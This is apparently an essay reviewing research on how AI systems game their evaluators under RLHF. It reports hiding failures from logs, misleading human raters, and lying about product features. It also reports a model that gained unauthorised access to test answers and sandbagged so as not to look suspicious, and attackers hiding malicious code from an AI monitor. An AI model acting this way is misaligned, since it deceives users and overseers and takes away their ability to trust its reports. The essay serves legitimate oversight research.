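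How quickly tricks are found and spread also makes a large difference. A salesperson gets four chances a year to learn how to game a quarterly commission rule, far fewer than a system gets when it trains against a frozen reward model. Her colleagues then have to learn the trick from her, whereas a trick that training reinforces in a chatbot reaches every user with the next release.

Employers can also pay a fixed wage of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, which works because people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus for each task. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent, because a system learns nothing if it gets the same reward whatever it does. The nearest substitutes are to optimise less or to penalise the system for moving far from its starting point.

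A company has to limit discretionary bonuses because workers may not trust it to pay them. AI developers don't face this constraint, since they owe the model no bonus and can change the reward whenever their staff find an exploit. The heavy use of formulas in business is therefore weak evidence that AI developers should use them as heavily.

Hiding the evaluator is harder to apply to chatbots, because one chatbot has millions of evaluators. Secrecy worked in China because effort spent on pleasing one supervisor did little to please the other. Agreement and praise appeal to many people, so a system that uses them gains approval whoever the rater is. Secrecy should work better against exploits tailored to a particular person, but a chatbot's rater is normally the user it is talking to. If the chatbot also has information about that user, it can tailor its behavior to them, as the model trained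 on simulated users did when it singled out the vulnerable 2%.

A developer could imitate the Chinese scheme by deciding only after the chatbot has answered whether the user or an outside reviewer will rate the answer. The reviewer would probably notice flattery more easily, as onlookers generally do. However, de Janvry and colleagues recommend hiding the evaluator's identity only where several people can judge the work about equally well. They warn that it might not help if one supervisor is clearly the better judge and the organisation knows which one. An outside reviewer may be better at checking facts, but the user knows what she needed the answer for.

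## How a gap in ability shifts the balance

Neither outside reviewers nor users can mark down a fault they never discover. People revise their judgement when they find out that something went wrong, and they may find out less often as AI systems take on harder work.

### Errors that never show

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what a system does. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software packages and the user judges its work from a log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention one of the packages, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

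Some invented values illustrate when hiding a failure is advantageous. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 points to the user, a visible failure −6, a hidden failure −8 and a skipped package 0. An honest attempt is then worth 2 points on average and an attempt that hides any failure is worth 1, but the user can only rate what she thinks happened.

| Her suspicion that a silent log hides a failure | Average rating of an honest attempt | Average rating of an attempt that hides failures |
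|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.4 |

Training favours hiding until the user's suspicion passes 75%. A user who keeps coming across broken packages will become that suspicious, but one who rarely needs those packages has no reason to.

Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and a sceptical user assumes that the assistant skipped it. Training then favours long, detailed logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

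They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their model. Let J be the true average value of a system's behaviour and J_obs its value as the evaluator sees it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates it and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose RLHF settles on behaviour that is worse than the best behaviour but looks better. J_obs is then higher and J is lower, so E⁺ has risen (deceptive inflation) or E⁻ has fallen (overjustification). The proof (Theorem 4.5) assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

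The evaluator in this model doesn't learn. Lang and colleagues point out that if she knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average even if she saw nothing. Experience with a system brings an evaluator closer to that knowledge, which is an argument for adaptive evaluators. But Lang and colleagues consider such complete knowledge unrealistic, and every round of training changes the behaviour she would need to know about.

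Developers can't fully correct for the evaluator's blind spots either. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the hiding command. Even a developer who knew exactly what she believed could therefore learn from her ratings only an average of how much she values the two cases, not whether she minds the command. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that allowed for what the evaluator couldn't see found it in three.

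### People judging work they can't fully check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this problem in real people. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators could read the passage or run the program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, the researchers compared a model before and after RLHF on 250 questions.

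| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, with two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

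Correctness barely changed after training. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes. The model's arguments for wrong answers, which had often been self-contradictory, became consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so the students depended more on the few tests they wrote themselves.

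The result became a standard example of RLHF going wrong, but it may be due in large part to how the researchers trained the models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code for the question task cut each passage off so early that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable for the model in training. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the gaming disappeared. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the study with people.

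Wen's team defends the design in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that people with limited time can't check a long article either, so a reward model that doesn't see the article is a realistic stand-in for them.

The critics have the better case about ordinary training, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The two experiments fit Lang and colleagues' analysis quite well. When the reward model had no access to the evidence, it could not reward the truth, and the system learned to be persuasive. Once the evidence was available, the system could score more easily by being right. However, when Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy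 stayed close to chance without falling, so hidden evidence may not be enough to cause gaming.

Neither experiment varied the evaluators' ability, so neither shows how the problem grows as systems improve.

### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure that growth. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent who tries to get past it, and they rate both with the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

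P = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equal players each win half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, and greater general ability doesn't always improve it. Engels and colleagues expect skill to plateau at low and high general ability, and they model it as rising linearly in between. A toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly cleverer toddler. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so extra intelligence helps neither. When language models wrote programs to play a simple counting game, the programs' skill roughly followed this pattern, levelling off once the models had found the winning strategy.

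The slopes matter more to a human evaluator than the gap itself, because her own general ability stays about the same while AI systems improve. Engels and colleagues measured them in four games between language models:

- In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. More able judges did better on most question sets, but more able debaters were no better at defeating the judge.
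- In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. Ability helped both sides, but it helped the villagers more.
- In a simulated AI company, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping. Ability helped the monitor but not the AI.
- In the code game, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it. Ability helped the attacker much more than the inspector, mainly because abler attackers more often wrote malicious code that worked. They were no better at disguising it.

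The researchers then asked whether a chain of overseers could handle a large gap in ability, with each model checking one slightly more able than itself. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the target is 800 points more able than the first overseer, but the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage against equally able opponents.

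| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Without the head start, splitting up the gap would only make things worse.

For a target 400 points more able than the first overseer, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game, using the best number of steps for each. Debate's rate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin picks the right side half the time. A random player almost never wins the other games, so debate's lead over them is less impressive than it looks.

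The players were all language models acting out roles, and their general ability was measured by public votes on chatbot answers, which can themselves be gamed. The framework is still useful for thinking about an evaluator who learns. Practice raises her rating, but she falls behind if the system improves faster. If she starts level with the system and gains 10 points a month while each month's new version gains 40, after a year she is 360 points behind and wins 11% of the time. The exception is a task where performance plateaus at a level she can reach, because further progress by the system then stops mattering.

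### Persuading the evaluator and reading the grader

An evaluator who is open to argument can learn from a more knowledgeable system, but the system can also talk her into a mistake. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI systems and skilled people could change the minds of members of the British public. The four studies covered 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again.

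| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them, and they could win bonuses of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but their improvement was not statistically significant. In the fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised donations by about 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a fundraising company raised them by 7 pence.

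The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

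Changing someone's view of a policy is different from getting bad work approved, and these participants had no task that would have exposed a false claim. Knowledge also gave them a little protection: the AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a rating collected at the end of a conversation captures opinion when it is most distorted, and a reward model updated with such ratings would keep the distortion after the rater had recovered. Hackenburg and colleagues coached the persuaders but not their audience, so it remains unclear whether people can learn to resist. Limiting how much a system may say before people rate it seems a more dependable defence than expecting them to sort true claims from false ones quickly.

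A more able system may also build its own model of what its grader wants, whereas the experiments on steering people's choices relied on researchers to build a good model of those people. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how strongly beliefs about a grader affect behaviour. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They then trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

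| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader valued honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or company leaders also rose during training. These results come from one model family, and the grader in the documents was automated. Højmark and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other kinds of task.

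If models treat human evaluators in the same way, they would quickly follow an improved standard, perhaps as soon as they read about the change. But they would follow a worse standard just as readily. They would also need less trial and error to exploit a new standard, so the slowness of human evaluation would protect evaluators less. Evaluators would get fewer warnings, too. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims only to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that does what the developer intends, so there are no errors to learn from.

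A system can also plan for auditors who check for implausibly high scores. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to a test's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Complete and partial checks

Some fixed metrics don't get easier to game as systems improve. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. A more able system will find more proofs, but it can't get a false statement accepted unless the checker has a bug. The person relying on the result doesn't have to follow the proof, which may be too hard for her to understand.

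She does have to understand the statement. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone wanted to prove that one quantity is never smaller than another and wrote this as "their difference is at least zero", they would get a valid proof of something trivial. The check is complete only for the statement she wrote. She still has much less to judge, and can do so before the system starts work and without listening to its arguments.

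*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed check with an AI judge in mathematics. The Google DeepMind team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in a demanding American school competition. One copy earned its reward from a program that compared its final answer with the correct one. Another was rewarded for convincing a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

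With the judge, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less and less related to whether the answers were right. The model learned to game an even weaker judge sooner. With the answer-checking program, accuracy reached 77.3%. The program ignores the reasoning, so a persuasive argument can't make it accept a wrong answer, but it would pass a lucky guess. Reward also fell more between training problems and new ones with the program than with the judge.

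The program stayed reliable because it checks exactly the property the researchers wanted, and checking that property requires no understanding of the solution. Being fixed doesn't explain its reliability, since the judge is a fixed metric too. A frozen judge falls behind just as a person does, and it can't improve the way a person can.

Test suites for software lie in between. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward depended on the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. A more able system can also attack the suite itself. Højmark and colleagues report that in METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. Ability makes this possible, but models differ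 in how often they do it, as the rates of gaming among coding agents showed. Developers can write more tests, but they need to understand the work well enough to know which ones are missing.

### Whether AI critics can restore the evaluator's position

Nobody has a complete check for essays, advice or most software. The main proposal is to give the evaluator help from an AI that is as able as the one she is judging. In debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, one system attacks another's claims, and the judge only has to decide which is right. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw once a system points it out, even if she could never have found it herself.

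Kenton and colleagues tested this by adding a critic to their mathematics experiment. The same model wrote a solution and then, under different instructions, a critique of it, and the judge read both. If the solution won a share r of the judge's votes, the critique scored 1 − r. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than they had without the critic, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level instead of declining. This closed about 45% of the gap between the unaided judge and the answer-checking program. Adding a reply from the solver made up for using a weaker judge.

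The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

But the critic can game the judge as well. In early trials without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also shut out some useful explanations. A similar remedy removed the AI's lead in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. Kenton and colleagues think the critic will probably game the judge unless developers restrict the players.

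Kenton and colleagues cite work by Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate between models not trained for it helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that, in earlier research, larger models produced work that was harder to criticise but were also better critics.

Human judges may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 then either debated a copy of itself or argued alone for one answer, which is closer to how people normally use a chatbot.

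| Judges and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate significantly improved people's answers, but a single adviser did not. The result in the last row falls just short of statistical significance. In most settings, debate gave weaker AI judges no comparable benefit, so replacing human judges with cheaper models could remove the advantage debate is supposed to provide.

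The results for human judges are encouraging but not reassuring. Their accuracy of 57.6% on a question with two possible answers isn't far above chance, and the debaters hadn't been trained to persuade a judge. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read a debate could answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the researchers describe as a transfer of the benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant. That test comes closest to measuring whether debate makes people better evaluators or only helps them with one verdict.

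Other proposals try to reduce the demands on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial debate requires a highly capable judge, and proposes that the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who checks a system's claims over several rounds and sometimes makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out.

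Suppose those rates are 20% and 10%. A false claim then survives one round at most 30% of the time, and five independent rounds at most about once in 400 attempts. If a more able system learns to choose false claims that pass the check 60% of the time, up to 17% could survive all five rounds. Practice can reduce the person's own mistakes, but even if it eliminated them, about 8% of the false claims would still get through in this example.

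## How the length of the interaction shifts the balance

A person can get better at judging a system with practice, but practice takes time, and the system can influence her while she practices. The optimistic and pessimistic hypotheses therefore predict different effects from longer interactions.

| Length | If people learn to see through flattery | If the system exploits or changes them |
|---|---|---|
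| One rating | Flattery works, because the evaluator has had no chance to learn | Flattery works, but she has the same standards as before |
| One long conversation | She notices contradictions and rates the system lower | Each further message brings her closer to the system's view |
| Weeks of use | She comes to rate a flattering assistant below an honest one | She relies on the flattering assistant more, or comes to expect flattery |
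| Many training rounds | Each refresh of the metric includes what users have learned | Each refresh also includes the ways in which they have changed |

Both hypotheses predict that flattery will win a single rating, and Cheng and colleagues' participants did rate flattering replies above critical ones. Over a whole conversation, the evidence favours the pessimistic prediction. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that discussing a political issue with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a single message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Besides being longer, a conversation lets the model answer objections. People can't test a political opinion by waiting for a result, as they can with code, so the extra time gave them little reason to become more sceptical.

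### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each about personal matters. The topics involved something unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as neglecting sleep, so automatic agreement could do harm. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and none remembered earlier conversations.

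People felt more understood by the flattering chatbot than by the neutral one. Over the three weeks, this feeling grew with both chatbots, but faster with the flattering one. No other measure taken after each conversation rose, and mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. Users of the flattering chatbot also found their conversations more helpful throughout and were more inclined to act on the advice.

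The flattering chatbot kept its lead in helpfulness, which it should have lost if these users had been learning to discount flattery. The effect of flattery therefore does not seem to wear off by itself within 12 conversations. But this doesn't show that people can't learn to discount flattery, because the trial gave them little to learn from. Nobody asked them to judge whether the advice was accurate, each person used only one chatbot, and advice about ending a friendship may take months to prove right or wrong.

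Some regular users do learn to distrust ChatGPT's feedback. Noshin and colleagues found that about 1.3% of the Reddit discussions they studied described a loss of trust caused by sycophancy. These users thought the feedback had become meaningless because ChatGPT would endorse any position.

Letting people compare chatbots may not stop them from preferring a flattering one either. In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with all three chatbots, without labels and in random order, then choose one to continue with. People chose the flattering chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Many may therefore have judged the advice reasonably well and preferred the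 flattering chatbot anyway. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for bringing people back would still be rewarding flattery.

The wording of the question seems to matter. In another of the team's studies, 391 people rated the flattering chatbot well above the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery also raised ratings of quality, but they compared it with critical replies.

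By the end of the three weeks, people were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the flattering chatbot as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than it was for the neutral chatbot. This shift appeared early and persisted, so it doesn't seem to have built up slowly. Users of the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people.

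The drop in satisfaction is the closest the trial came to finding shaping. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that effortlessly understands people leads them to hold their friends to a higher standard. However, both effects were only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and neither shows that people came to treat agreement as a sign of good advice.

Flattery could also keep people from hearing a second opinion from someone who might tell them the chatbot was wrong. In a study of 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with the flattering chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand.

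### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found much less influence in a longer experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

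| Treatment | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change in support on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Some of the open conversation's effect would probably fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. If the same were true here, about 8 of the 21 points would remain, still far more than the covert chatbot achieved in two months.

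Long exposure alone therefore doesn't strongly shape users' views. One likely reason is that the covert chatbot had few chances to influence users, because someone who mostly wants recipes and help with emails rarely mentions economic policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments built around openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users to have such conversations.

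That reassurance applies less well to the standards people use to judge answers. An assistant can flatter its users in almost every conversation, whatever the subject, so eight weeks of use would contain far more flattery than argument about one policy. A flattering assistant also agrees with what its users already think, while the covert chatbot had to argue against their views. And a system can get a good rating at the end of a conversation without changing the user's opinion permanently.

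### Reliance after a month

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use either text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

In a month-long experiment, people who talked with ChatGPT for longer each day ended up more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. They were also lonelier and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so dependence may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Average use did not grow over the month, staying close to five minutes a day.

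Heavy use and dependence are linked, whatever the cause, and this affects whose ratings a developer receives. The heaviest user in the trial averaged nearly 28 minutes a day, more than five times the overall average. If people gave ratings in proportion to their use, this person would count more than five times as much as an average user. A reward model updated with these ratings would lean towards the preferences of the people most attached to the chatbot, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

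### What frequent users learn

Long experience can also sharpen people's judgement. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine people to judge whether a human or an AI had written each of a series of non-fiction articles. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and AI models wrote the other half from the same headlines. Five of the judges often used AI models for writing and editing, while the other four used them only for other tasks or not at all.

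| First set of 60 articles | Four judges who did not write with AI | Five judges who often did |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles they caught | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles they wrongly flagged | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The inexperienced judges did little better than chance but were almost as confident as the experts. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew the particular words that AI models overused. The five experts eventually judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

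The study had few judges, and the researchers looked for the last four experts after seeing how well the first one did. People with an eye for style may also be more likely to take up editing AI text. Still, the gap is so large that practice probably explains at least part of it.

Russell and colleagues never told the judges which answers were right, but the experts had already received that kind of feedback at work. Anyone who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows that ChatGPT wrote it, so the experts had learned from examples of AI writing that they knew were AI writing, which the researchers later asked them to identify. They didn't automatically learn whether the claims in each draft were true, so the same experience might not make someone good at catching errors.

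The skill did not always carry over to new models. One expert had caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets. That rate fell to 17% on articles from OpenAI's o1-pro, a model released during the study, and to zero when the researchers told o1-pro to make its writing sound human. Another expert, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the set that included Claude's writing. The majority vote stayed accurate because the experts relied on different clues, so one model's articles rarely fooled all of them.

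The researchers also turned the experts' explanations into a written guide for GPT-4o. With the guide, GPT-4o caught only 3% of the articles that o1-pro had tried to make sound human, while the experts' majority vote caught them all. In this case, much of what the experts had learned was lost when it became a fixed rule. But the best commercial detector, which is fixed software, caught as many AI articles overall as the experts' majority vote, although it wrongly flagged a few human ones.

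### Feedback and exposure

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people need feedback. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In the main experiments, the adviser was an AI model told to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, even a false one. For the first four questions, the helpful version always argued for the right answer and the unhelpful version always for the wrong one. The researchers then measured how often participants accepted the AI's advice on the fifth.

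| Did participants learn the correct answer after each conversation? | Accepted the helpful adviser's answer | Accepted the unhelpful adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people were no more wary of an adviser that was always wrong than of one that was always right, even after four conversations. Students in the first experiment initially got only 49% of the questions right, so they could seldom tell from their own knowledge that the adviser was wrong. People asking a chatbot about something unfamiliar are in much the same position.

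Even with feedback, people learned slowly. In the first experiment, students saw the unhelpful adviser get the first four questions wrong, but it still persuaded 61% of them to accept its answer to the final question, which they had been unsure about. Students recognised that the adviser was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations. An evaluator who attributes a system's bad advice to ignorance may keep trusting it on subjects she thinks it knows.

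Feedback also helps a system that behaves well until it has something to gain. In the same experiment, 24 students had an adviser that was right four times and then argued for a false answer. It persuaded 96% of them. The adversary in the trust game likewise repaid generously before it stopped. Checking every answer would expose the change only after the student had accepted the bad advice on the fifth question.

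How much an evaluator can learn depends on how often she finds out whether an answer was good. A programmer who runs each change might get 60 results from 60 conversations. Someone who asks the same assistant about a quarrel might have 60 conversations and never find out whether the advice was sound, despite having just as much exposure to the assistant's charm. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the persuasive strategy most associated with success.

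Some feedback comes late or is hard to interpret. A failed job application could reflect a bad cover letter, a weak candidate or a strong field, so the applicant may not blame the chatbot that wrote the letter. The debugging students made this kind of mistake within 15 minutes when they blamed their own prompts. Over a year, an applicant has many more possible explanations.

### Rating advice after the outcome

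A developer can supply some of the missing feedback by asking people to rate advice only after they know how it turned out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid the wait by replacing the real outcome with a simulated one.

It addresses a weakness in ordinary ratings. When a user rates advice immediately, she has to predict how useful it will be, and the advice itself affects her prediction. A system can therefore raise its rating by making her too optimistic. In simplified form:

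- immediate rating = the value she expects, given what the system has led her to believe
- hindsight rating = the value she gets, given what actually happens or what a separate simulation produces

The simulation should not depend on what the system told her. Then even an inaccurate simulation gives the system no reason to mislead her, because no false claim will improve the simulated outcome.

Liang and colleagues score a purchase that lacks a required feature at −1 and no purchase at 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none, a chatbot can lie and tell her that one of the televisions has it. She then buys it and leaves happy, but her true score is −1. An honest chatbot disappoints her, but her score is 0. The lie therefore gets a better rating than the honest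 answer if she rates the chatbot immediately, but a worse one if she rates it in hindsight.

The researchers trained small language models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and university courses. A larger model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and chose between pairs of interactions. When feedback was immediate, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their choices fell. Both rose when feedback came after the simulated outcomes. In the shopping task, the model trained on immediate feedback learned to claim features that the products did not have.

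They then tested two trained shopping advisers on 200 people, who rated the advice after deciding whether to buy and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
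| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have thought the advisers equally good. People's immediate ratings were significantly correlated with the true value of their decisions for the adviser trained with hindsight, but not for the other adviser. The people and the question were of the same kind in both cases, but the rating was no longer a useful measure for the adviser that had been trained on such ratings.

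Shopping for one required feature is an easy case for hindsight because the customer knew what she needed, the chatbot was her only source of information, and the product either had the feature or did not. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with longer and more complicated consequences would need more elaborate simulations. Training with hindsight also reduced sycophancy only slightly on a general test, from 0.685 for the original model to 0.667.

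Rating a system in hindsight protects against false expectations, but not against the system changing what the user wants. Alice, whose assistant talked her out of caring about healthy food, would rate it highly a year later because she would be content by then. Training a system on such ratings rewards it for causing the change, which is the incentive MONA was designed to remove. Simulated outcomes reduce this problem because nobody has to live with the system for a year before rating it, but the people who judge the simulation still need to know what Alice wanted at the start.

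### When the system is learning too

None of the experiments that lasted for weeks trained its chatbot on people's reactions during the study. In the four-round RLHF experiment, the system kept learning but the judge never changed. Long-term learning by both the system and its judge therefore remains largely untested, although developers of live products already run such a process.

The system may get many more chances to learn than any one user does. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a developer could update a model about 100 times during a three-week trial like the one on flattery. Someone who used the model 12 times during the trial would get a different version each time. Her experience with one version would protect her from the next only if the two had similar faults. The expert who was fooled by o1-pro shows how badly that protection can fail.

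Developers can pool what many users learn, which helps make up for how slowly each person learns. If a thousand customers discover a false claim in one afternoon, the reward for it can fall at the next update. But new users keep arriving with no experience of the system. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on an AI adviser at first and became more cautious only after seeing it make mistakes. If a product grows quickly, many of its ratings will come from people who have not yet seen its mistakes.

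Waiting for outcomes slows this process further. Suppose a developer waits 30 days before asking whether advice turned out well, but updates the system every five hours. The system will go through 144 updates before the first answer arrives, and that answer will be about a version that has since been replaced. Delayed ratings are therefore safest when updates are also slow, or when the developer uses them to decide whether the quick ratings can still be trusted. Simulating outcomes avoids the wait, but only works where the simulation is good enough.
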